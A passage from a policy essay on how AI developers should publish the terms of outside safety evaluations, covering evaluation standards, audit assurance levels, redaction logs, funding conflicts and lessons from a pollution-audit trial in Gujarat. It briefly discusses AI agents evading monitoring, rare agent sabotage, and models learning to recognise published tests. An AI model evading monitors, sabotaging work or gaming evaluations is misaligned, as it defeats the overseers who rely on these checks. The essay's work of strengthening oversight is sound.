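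Later AI models may train on published descriptions of tests and learn to recognise those tests. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses. Developers and evaluators therefore have good reason to leave test questions, invented scenarios and the timing of surprise checks out of the published terms. They can still publish a term such as "the evaluator may choose its own sample of logs without notice". A model can learn very little from this term, but staff who know about it have a reason to behave well all year.

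Another worry is that publication would turn immature practice into a standard. Evaluators still disagree about how to test for scheming, for instance, and the first widely published agreements could become the norm just because they came first. Companies might also shape their agreements to score well in rankings. The Transparency Index gives some support to this worry, since companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and some of that difference probably reflects effort spent on the paperwork.

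But a company that publishes its agreement doesn't oblige anyone else to copy it, and comparing different agreements helps show which ones work. Evaluators are also working on standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes staff contributions to the AEF-1 standard and to STREAM, which sets out what companies should share to show that their tests are rigorous. So far, STREAM mainly covers tests related to chemical and biological weapons. After its four-company pilot, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. A bad standard would hurt an evaluator more than most, so METR's willingness to go ahead is some evidence in favour of setting standards.

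### The incentive to be vague

The legal objection is harder to answer. If a company publishes precise terms and a detail proves false, regulators, investors and customers can hold it against the company. Saying that it "works with outside experts as appropriate" carries almost no risk. A cautious lawyer will prefer the vague wording, so a demand for publication could produce a lot of text that is no use to anyone.

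In one of the White House commitments, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is so vague that it would be hard to show a company had broken it. The two researchers who scored the commitments initially agreed on about 76% of their scores, and they name ambiguous wording as a main reason they disagreed.

It helps if companies publish what they have agreed or already done, without presenting it as a promise. A company can check a statement such as "the evaluator had access for fifteen working days" against its own records, so it is unlikely to get this wrong by accident. It also helps if evaluators can publish the terms themselves, since they have less reason to be vague. Amodei has accepted this in principle. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) quotes his pledge that evaluators may publish "the access they received or didn't receive".

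Neither remedy removes the incentive completely. A law that punished honest mistakes in companies' statements more heavily than silence would make them say less.

### Would developers invite fewer evaluators?

Outside evaluation is still mostly voluntary, and a company that finds publicity uncomfortable can stop inviting evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". METR took care in its May report not to invite salient comparisons between the four companies. A reader's comment on that report points to a footnote acknowledging that any of the companies could have left the pilot silently. Fewer companies might have taken part if METR had insisted on naming all those that joined and all those that left.

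Access at the leading companies has grown as evaluators have become more open about their terms, which weakens this argument for secrecy. In spring 2024, critics often complained that developers barely used external evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no such access since. The only recent case critics could find was limited access that Google DeepMind had given the UK's institute.

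That complaint no longer applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published ten reviews, pre-release evaluations and tests of monitoring systems involving the two companies. Some of the reviews disclosed that the developer could redact or block them, and both companies still invited METR back.

This suggests that companies under enough pressure will tolerate published terms, but it doesn't prove that openness caused the extra access. Public alarm about AI, especially after the Hugging Face incident, probably contributed far more. Companies under less pressure may not tolerate published terms, and xAI's disclosures shrank between the Future of Life Institute's two comparisons.

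A requirement that applied only to companies with evaluators would make this worse, because a company could avoid it by having none. It would be better to expect every frontier developer to publish something, even if only a sentence saying that nobody outside the company tested the model. California already comes close by requiring large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

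### What to publish and what to withhold

Developers should publish any term that affects how much weight a finding deserves. This covers who did the evaluation, what they were asked to examine, how long they had, what access they received or were refused, who paid, who could redact or block the report, and any later changes to these terms. Most of this fits on one page, which a company can publish when the evaluation begins, or at the model's release if the scope would reveal an unannounced product.

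The arguments don't support publishing the entire contract. Readers don't need the evaluators' login arrangements or the names of every employee the evaluators may approach. No one should publish test questions, working attacks, or descriptions of weaknesses the company hasn't fixed.

Whether to publish evidence needs to be decided separately for each kind of material, because the objections about trade secrets and attackers apply much more strongly to evidence. Requiring companies to publish every worrying result might even discourage them from looking for risks. METR has acknowledged this problem, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR suggests sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This seems sensible for material such as the analysis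 that Anthropic removed in November.

If a company withholds evidence from an evaluator, that fact should be published with the terms. NDTV quotes METR as promising that its report from inside Anthropic will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Readers who know that an evaluator never saw the training data, for example, can allow for that gap without learning anything about the data.

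## What should published terms specify?

Published terms should make clear what the evaluator could have found and what it was free to report. This takes about eleven pieces of information, most of which need only a sentence or two. Evaluators have written standards that cover most of them, but the standards are weakest on what happens when the evaluator and developer disagree, when a finding is unfavorable, or when either side wants to end the arrangement.

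### AEF-1, a standard for any evaluation

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. METR and Transluce adopted it early. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published examples of the requirements, grouped under five headings, and of how it meets them.

The standard begins with sufficient access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety training or filters. The developer doesn't have to provide anything, but SecureBio publicly reports which versions it had for each test and says so if it thinks its access was inadequate.

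To minimise conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses whether it received funding and never accepts money that depends on the results. Some companies pay the costs of an assessment, and others pay nothing. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up. Developers see its report before publication so they can point out confidential business information.

The requirement for transparent methods and results covers what a specialist needs to interpret a score, such as which tests SecureBio ran, with what tools and settings, on which version of the model and over what period. SecureBio goes further than the standard by keeping one set of tasks entirely private and comparing the model's scores on those tasks and on others. A model that does much worse on the private set may have been trained on the others.

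Finally, AEF-1 covers sensitive information. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological details and protected intellectual property, but developers cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is useful but rather crude, because a report may contain ten conclusions and a reader needs to know which of them depended on the missing evidence.

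### Stricter conditions for embedded evaluators

AEF-1 suits a short test as well as a long one. An embedded evaluator judges the company as well as its models, so the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September, ask for more. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, gives them other significant business, or pays them according to what they find.
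2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, through a time-limited process.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on after a bad report.
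5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other outsiders. They can also speak candidly to relevant staff, one to one.

An agreement with a single evaluator can't satisfy the second condition, but it can let that evaluator publish its disagreements. The fourth condition is the hardest to write into a contract, because a company can retaliate by not inviting the evaluator back.

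METR's own rules of October 2026 overlap with the letter on private interviews and openness about access, but differ on redaction. The letter's signatories want to limit what a company can redact. METR's rule limits what the company can conceal about its redactions, so it helps readers even when the contract lets the company redact anything non-public. METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions under this rule in November. Good terms would include both protections.

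METR also labels its published evaluations by whether a developer took part. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations, twelve of which were partnerships. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models and had no company involvement. A reader can tell from the label that no developer had a chance to influence those three.

### How much can a reader rely on an audit?

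*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for deciding what published terms should specify. At higher levels, auditors spend longer, see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an auditing research institute.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
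|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Sloppy safety practice; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
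| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

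At AAL-2, auditors still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a clean report at that level is decent evidence against carelessness but not against fraud. Few readers would guess this from the word "audit", so publishing the level would help them.

Real arrangements don't match any one level exactly. METR's work inside Anthropic resembles AAL-3 because it is ongoing. But at AAL-3 several accredited auditors could examine anything they liked, and METR cannot see the model architecture. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to. SecureBio's four days with Astra were too short even for AAL-1. An evaluator that publishes a level should also publish the details of the arrangement.

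### Eleven fields, and where the standards disagree

These documents agree on the basics: evaluators should control their conclusions, their pay should not depend on what they find, and readers should learn what access they had. But this is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be, because much the same people produced all of the documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Transluce and Apollo, and Brundage signed the letter alongside people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, wrote in August 2025 that prescribed standards for this work did not yet exist.

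The terms should start with scope, stating which claims and models the evaluator examined, whether the evaluation covered internal deployment, and anything important that the two sides left out. METR's proposals are good examples because each is built around a specific question, such as whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm. If the terms mention only "our latest model", readers may assume that the evaluator also examined a stronger model that staff were already using.

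The terms should list separately what access the evaluator requested, what the company granted and what it refused. Otherwise a reader who learns that the evaluator never saw the training code can't tell whether it asked to. The letter's signatories treat privileged access as a minimum condition, while SecureBio will work with less and publish the shortfall. SecureBio's approach makes sense for a test before release, when the alternative may be no outside test. But an evaluator checking whether a company keeps its promises needs a minimum level of access, because the company could otherwise withhold the records that show it broke them.

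To see whether an evaluator's findings came early enough to change anything, readers need the dates of the evaluator's access and the dates when training finished, when staff began using the model and when the company released it. They also need to know when a finding stops applying. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them fails. For example, a finding about a chatbot might lapse when the company lets the chatbot control a computer.

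The terms should also specify who chose the evaluation methods. Assessors who only check the developer's own tests may miss the same problems those tests miss, and are more likely to find them with their own methods. Brundage and colleagues want a standardised process in which auditors can still set their own criteria. These aims conflict somewhat, because companies can prepare more easily for a more standardised procedure. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping the test questions private while still publishing who chose the tests.

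The useful facts about staff interviews are how many people the evaluator spoke to, who picked them, and whether another employee sat in. A company that insists on approving interviewees should at least publish how many requests it turned down.

The clearest disagreement is over payment. SecureBio lets some developers cover its costs. METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies. The letter's signatories would allow a fee if the evaluator had no other significant business with the company, while Brundage and colleagues would require someone else to pay at AAL-3 and above. Anthropic says evaluators also shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Whichever rule is best, the terms should disclose the fee, any free computing, and the share of the evaluator's income that comes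 from the company. They should also state any cooling-off period before the evaluator's staff can take a job at the company.

Everyone accepts that companies may redact material to protect intellectual property, but a broad reading of that category could hide important evidence. Anthropic, for example, counts compute and training information as commercially sensitive, yet this is some of the most important evidence on questions such as how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. The terms should therefore name the particular kinds of material the company may redact, such as "the size of training runs", instead of a broad legal category.

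The terms also need to set a deadline for the company to request redactions, which seems to be what the letter's signatories mean by a "time-limited" process. They also need to say when each redaction expires or comes up for review. Details of a security weakness may be harmless once the company has fixed it, and many commercial secrets in this fast-moving field probably lose most of their value within a year or two.

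Published terms should also specify who decides disputes. At Anthropic, METR can object publicly, but readers then learn only that the two sides disagree. Evaluators may also be reluctant to object. According to a reader's comment on METR's May report, METR acknowledged applying a "relatively high bar" before pushing back on redactions. It would be better for both sides to appoint a referee at the start who could read any disputed passage and rule on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AAL-3, where an oversight body receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The drawback of a referee is that one more person sees the confidential information.

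An evaluator's access to the board matters because the executives who receive a worrying finding may also be trying to meet a release date. The terms need only state whether the evaluator can contact the board without an executive's permission. The final report can then state whether the evaluator did so.

A company may take no action on a serious problem that an evaluator reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) recommends that developers' model reports explain how test results inform decisions. Evaluation terms could apply the same idea in advance by specifying who must reply to an adverse finding, how soon, whether the reply will be public, and whether the release has to wait.

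Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is sensible, but if the report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn that the company nearly released a faulty one. When METR updated one of its own reviews in May, it published both versions, with an appendix on the differences. A report on a repaired system could likewise describe the system before and after the repair.

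Finally, the terms should specify how either side can end the arrangement. The companies in METR's spring pilot could have left without anyone outside knowing. Evaluators also need to be able to withdraw, and SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if it thinks the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. But a company that can end the work without notice and forbid the evaluator to mention it has something close to a veto. A notice period would help, as would a right for the evaluator to publish its findings so far and disclose that the work has stopped.

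### An invented example

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkfield, hires an evaluator, Tern, to examine Heron, a model that Larkfield uses internally to write code. After the evaluation, Larkfield publishes how the terms applied. It could fill in six of the fields badly or well.

| Field | Weak sentence | Sentence that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Tern assessed the safety of our latest models." | "Tern tested one claim, that Heron did not evade our monitoring during internal use in March and April. It did not examine Heron 2, which our staff have used since 12 April." |
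| Access | "Tern received extensive access." | "Tern asked for monitoring alerts, agent logs and training code. We gave it every alert and a 5% sample of the logs, which Tern drew at random. We refused the training code." |
| Dates | "Tern completed its work before release." | "Tern had access for 20 working days, from 3 to 28 May. Our staff began using Heron on 1 March, and we released it on 15 June." |
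| Staff interviews | "Tern spoke to relevant staff." | "Tern interviewed nine employees, seven of whom it chose. Nobody else from Larkfield was present. We declined two requests." |
| Payment | "Tern is fully independent." | "We paid Tern a fixed fee of $400,000, whatever it concluded. That is 12% of its income this year. Nobody on its team owns our shares." |
| Redaction | "We removed only sensitive information." | "We had ten working days to request redactions of customer data, unfixed security weaknesses and unannounced products. We made three requests. Tern disputed one, and the referee upheld it." |

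An outsider can check the release date directly, but the other checks mostly depend on people who were involved. Tern knows what it asked for, and nine employees know whether anyone else was in the room. Any of them could contradict a false statement if Larkfield's contracts let them, but nobody could disprove a claim as vague as "extensive access".

The better sentences also make Larkfield look worse in places, because they show that staff had used Heron for two months before Tern arrived and that a newer model was already in use. Larkfield's lawyers would probably prefer the wording in the other column, so Tern should have the right to publish these facts itself.

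Tern's report then needs a redaction log. Suppose it reached eight numbered conclusions.

| What is missing | Reason | Conclusions affected | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the monitoring system chooses which actions to check | Unfixed weakness | 2, in part | After 90 days |
| How much agent work ran outside the monitoring, by project | Unannounced products; Tern disputed this | 5 and 6, mainly | After one year |
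| Names of two customers in the logs | Customer data | None | None planned |

Tern would write above the log: "Five of our eight conclusions do not depend on withheld evidence. One depends on it in part, and two depend mainly on it." Readers would have to take conclusions 5 and 6 mainly on Tern's word, and conclusion 2 partly on it, but could judge the other five on the published evidence.

METR's November report on Anthropic did much of this, with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Because that statement doesn't identify the findings, readers have to work out for themselves which conclusions to discount, and by how much.

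A count can also mislead, because conclusion 5 might matter more than the other seven together, and an evaluator could make the proportion look better by splitting one safe conclusion into three. Tern should say which conclusions it considers most important. The log should still include any redactions that Tern can't describe without revealing the secret, with a note that it cannot say more.

### What could go to a regulator or board alone?

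A developer could give parts of several fields only to a regulator or its board, but every field should appear in some form in the public version. Employees who spoke to the evaluator need protection from their employer as well as from publicity, so the public version should give only the number of interviews. The board and the regulator usually don't need the names either. If the exact list of systems that the evaluator did not examine would help an intruder, the developer could give it only to the regulator and tell the public that the list exists and roughly how much of the company it covers. Passages involved in a redaction dispute could be handled the same way. The developer could also disclose the exact fee only to the regulator if the public version gave a range and the share of the evaluator's income that the fee makes up.

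Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary or redacted report while giving the full one to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The board is a sensible recipient for reports of a problem the company is still fixing. But a finding that the company broke a public promise should also go to a regulator, and preferably to the public, because directors have a duty to the company and may prefer to keep the matter quiet.

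Sending too much to regulators alone can also leave mistakes undetected. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment", because the science of losing control of AI is still so immature. A regulator may have no one able to find a mistake in a difficult analysis, whereas outside researchers might find it within a week of publication. This is a strong reason to limit regulator-only material and review it regularly.

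Some information may go only to a regulator or board, but the public should always learn how many of a report's conclusions depend on withheld evidence and whether the developer or the evaluator ended the work early. Readers would misjudge the report without those facts.

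## Who should choose, pay and check the evaluators?

Someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator and set the fee, and a second team should recheck part of the evaluator's work. The developer now picks the evaluator, decides what it can see, and sometimes pays for the work. In the best experiment on this problem, changing these incentives made auditors much more honest. But the experiment concerned factory pollution in India, and some of its remedies would be hard to copy.

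### Where the conflict comes from

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will lose business. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

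Refusing fees, as METR does, only partly frees an evaluator from dependence on developers. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The need for good relationships was also one reason METR let companies leave its four-company pilot without a public announcement.

Evaluators can also have personal ties to the companies they examine. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. He is right, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best evaluators. It is more practical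 to make sure that an evaluator's next job doesn't depend on the company it has just examined.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But the factories chose their auditors and often paid them less than the measurements would have cost.

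Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial they ran with the regulator. The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
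- **Payment:** A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants outside the new system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- **Back-checks:** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

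Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers' back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

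The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator responded to readings more than ten times over the limit with a closure notice or a power cut over 70% of the time. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, so plants only moderately over it seem to have changed little.

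Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

The trial is good evidence that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern outside Gujarat, from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

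The effect in Gujarat probably wouldn't be the same size for AI evaluators. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. An AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to soften its tone or leave an awkward question out of the scope. Better incentives should help with this too, but the improvement would be much harder to measure.

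Back-checks are also harder for AI because evaluators still disagree about what to measure, whereas two teams using the same instruments at the same chimney should get similar numbers. But a second team could repeat some of the work, by rerunning a test on the same checkpoint or rereading a random sample of transcripts to see whether the report describes them fairly. Rereading would have been especially useful in the Hugging Face investigation, where AI agents did most of the reading and made serious errors.

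Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators, and they have different specialities. A biosecurity group, for example, would be a poor choice to test a model for scheming. A random draw might therefore be between only two or three organisations, but it would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient one.

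Assignments would also have to last longer than a single evaluation. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI developer's systems are at least as hard to learn, so a term of two or three years seems reasonable.

The hardest feature to copy is the regulator's power to cut off a plant's electricity. Few findings about a frontier developer carry a comparable penalty, so more honest reports might change its behaviour much less than a plant's.

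### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to bank inspectors, and their working conditions are similar, since both groups sit among the staff and see internal records. But a regulator employs the inspectors and decides where to send them, and the bank can't ask for a different team. Anthropic chose METR, and could presumably choose another evaluator next year.

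Even inspectors with those protections can become too close to the banks they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its work. His 2009 report found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides more systematic evidence. Federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two treated each bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient.

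The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They attributed the difference mainly to state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. Cooling-off periods for AI evaluators may therefore do less than people expect. Whom the evaluator answers to, and what other goals that body has, probably matter more. The leniency was visible only because two supervisors examined the same bank, which is another reason to have a second evaluator.

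Jacob Krell thinks METR's six-person team is too small. He writes in Global Security Mag that bank oversight also has rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He says small teams make real findings in the areas they have time to reach, but calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

He is too pessimistic about sampling. A random sample can be a good guide to common problems, such as how often staff ignore monitoring alerts, and six people could check a few hundred alerts. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If one agent run in 10,000 involved sabotage, a random sample of 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. Six people can therefore judge whether Anthropic's routine practices work, but they can't rule out a rare, serious incident without good tools for searching the remaining records.

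Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. METR would struggle to supply them because, CNBC reports, it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are already more than a tenth of the organisation.

### Where the money comes from

METR has much more funding than it used to. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, and CNBC puts the total contributions it received in 2024 at $13.6 million. The money comes mostly from foundations and individual donors. METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

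METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In an earlier post, one of *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she blamed part of the difficulty on the "skyrocketing" pay that AI companies offer. At that time METR was open to donations from individual employees of those companies if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding, but it now refuses such donations.

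Some critics also question where the evaluators' funders get their money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund organisations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR names neither organisation on its public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete.

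Even if Bass were right, the conflict of interest would be weaker than one created by a fee, because Anthropic could not stop the donations after a bad report. But a donor with a large holding in Anthropic could lose money if METR's report was bad. METR could address this by naming its largest donors publicly and asking them to declare any substantial stake in a company it evaluates.

For-profit evaluators have to consider their investors or other clients. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. If much of such a firm's revenue came from developers, a harsh report could cost it money.

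Accenture has the clearest conflict. Anthropic pays it directly for Faculty's embedded evaluation. NPR found that Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if a report frightened customers. Anthropic defended paying for the work by saying it was important and urgent, but said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources".

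### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer also employs the people evaluators most need to talk to. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, both linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property,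 which he denied.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express), its research leaders said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the former employees that being able to monitor models is important, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

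Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets and to keep the details of a personnel case private. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties, but it signed an agreement with METR in November. Still, the harm to evaluation doesn't depend much on whose account is true. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz also expects a chilling effect regardless of what happened.

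An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, and may avoid them all. Developers could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator. Before a company dismissed someone over such a conversation, a person outside its management could review the evidence in confidence. This would also protect the company, which could cite an independent judgement without publishing the details.

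### Five alternatives

The table compares five ways to reduce the developer's control. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government agency supervises it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The developer, unless the fund's rules prevent it | Developers, through the fund | The fund's trustees, by paying for repeat tests |
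| Assignment by a third party | An independent body, partly at random | The developer at a fixed price, or a fund | A second evaluator whom the same body assigns |
| Accreditation | The developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | The accrediting body, which can withdraw approval |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Legislators, public auditors and courts |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | Member companies, if it follows FINRA | A government agency, if it follows FINRA |

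A pooled fund would be affordable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their more thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $30 million a year, less than half of what METR raised in six months. But a fund would do little if developers could still choose a lenient evaluator, a point Duflo and colleagues make about central payment without random assignment. The fund's trustees would also need to be independent of the companies that pay into it.

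Assignment by a third party deals with the conflict of interest most directly, and Gujarat has shown that it can work on a large scale. According to J-PAL, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state since 2015, so officials and auditors have no say. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. For AI, the assigning body would need enough expertise to match evaluators to questions, and the developer should be able to object to an evaluator that works for a rival. The body could also become too friendly with developers, so it should publish its choices and how often the second evaluator disagreed with the first.

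Accreditation mainly keeps out incompetent evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license "independent verification organisations", told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence helps prevent this only if the licensing body inspects the evaluators' work. Gujarat's auditors were certified the whole time they were filing false reports.

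American public companies choose and pay their own auditors, but under stronger oversight. Since 2002, a private nonprofit corporation has decided who may audit them, investigated auditors and imposed fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued that companies should also have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for business, although a developer can refuse it access unless the law requires it. Evidence on bank supervisors suggests that a national institute might still be lenient towards a company that its government considers vital to growth or defence, just as state supervisors gave weight to the local economy. Institutes from different countries could recheck each other's work, and the British and American ones have run joint tests. Governments can also fund private evaluators to do the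 testing, as the UK's institute does with METR.

In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body similar to FINRA. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before Amodei published his essay. Such a body could set one standard for all its members and employ more specialists than any single evaluator can. But if the largest developers controlled its board, they would jointly choose their own evaluator, and might write standards that favored them over smaller rivals. Most board members should therefore come from outside the industry, and the supervising agency should be able to order repeat tests.

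Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the failures that testers find. Her point applies to all five arrangements. The Gujarat results support it, since the plants that cleaned up were the ones that expected punishment.

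Having a third party assign evaluators, with fixed pay and random rechecks of their work, would most closely match what worked in Gujarat. Accreditation could provide the list of evaluators, and a pooled fund could pay them. Developers could try part of this now by letting an outside body pick a second evaluator to recheck a random portion of the first one's work. Anthropic would be a good place to start because no one outside the company, apart from METR itself, can currently tell whether METR has read the evidence correctly.

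## What have developers promised to tell each other about risks?

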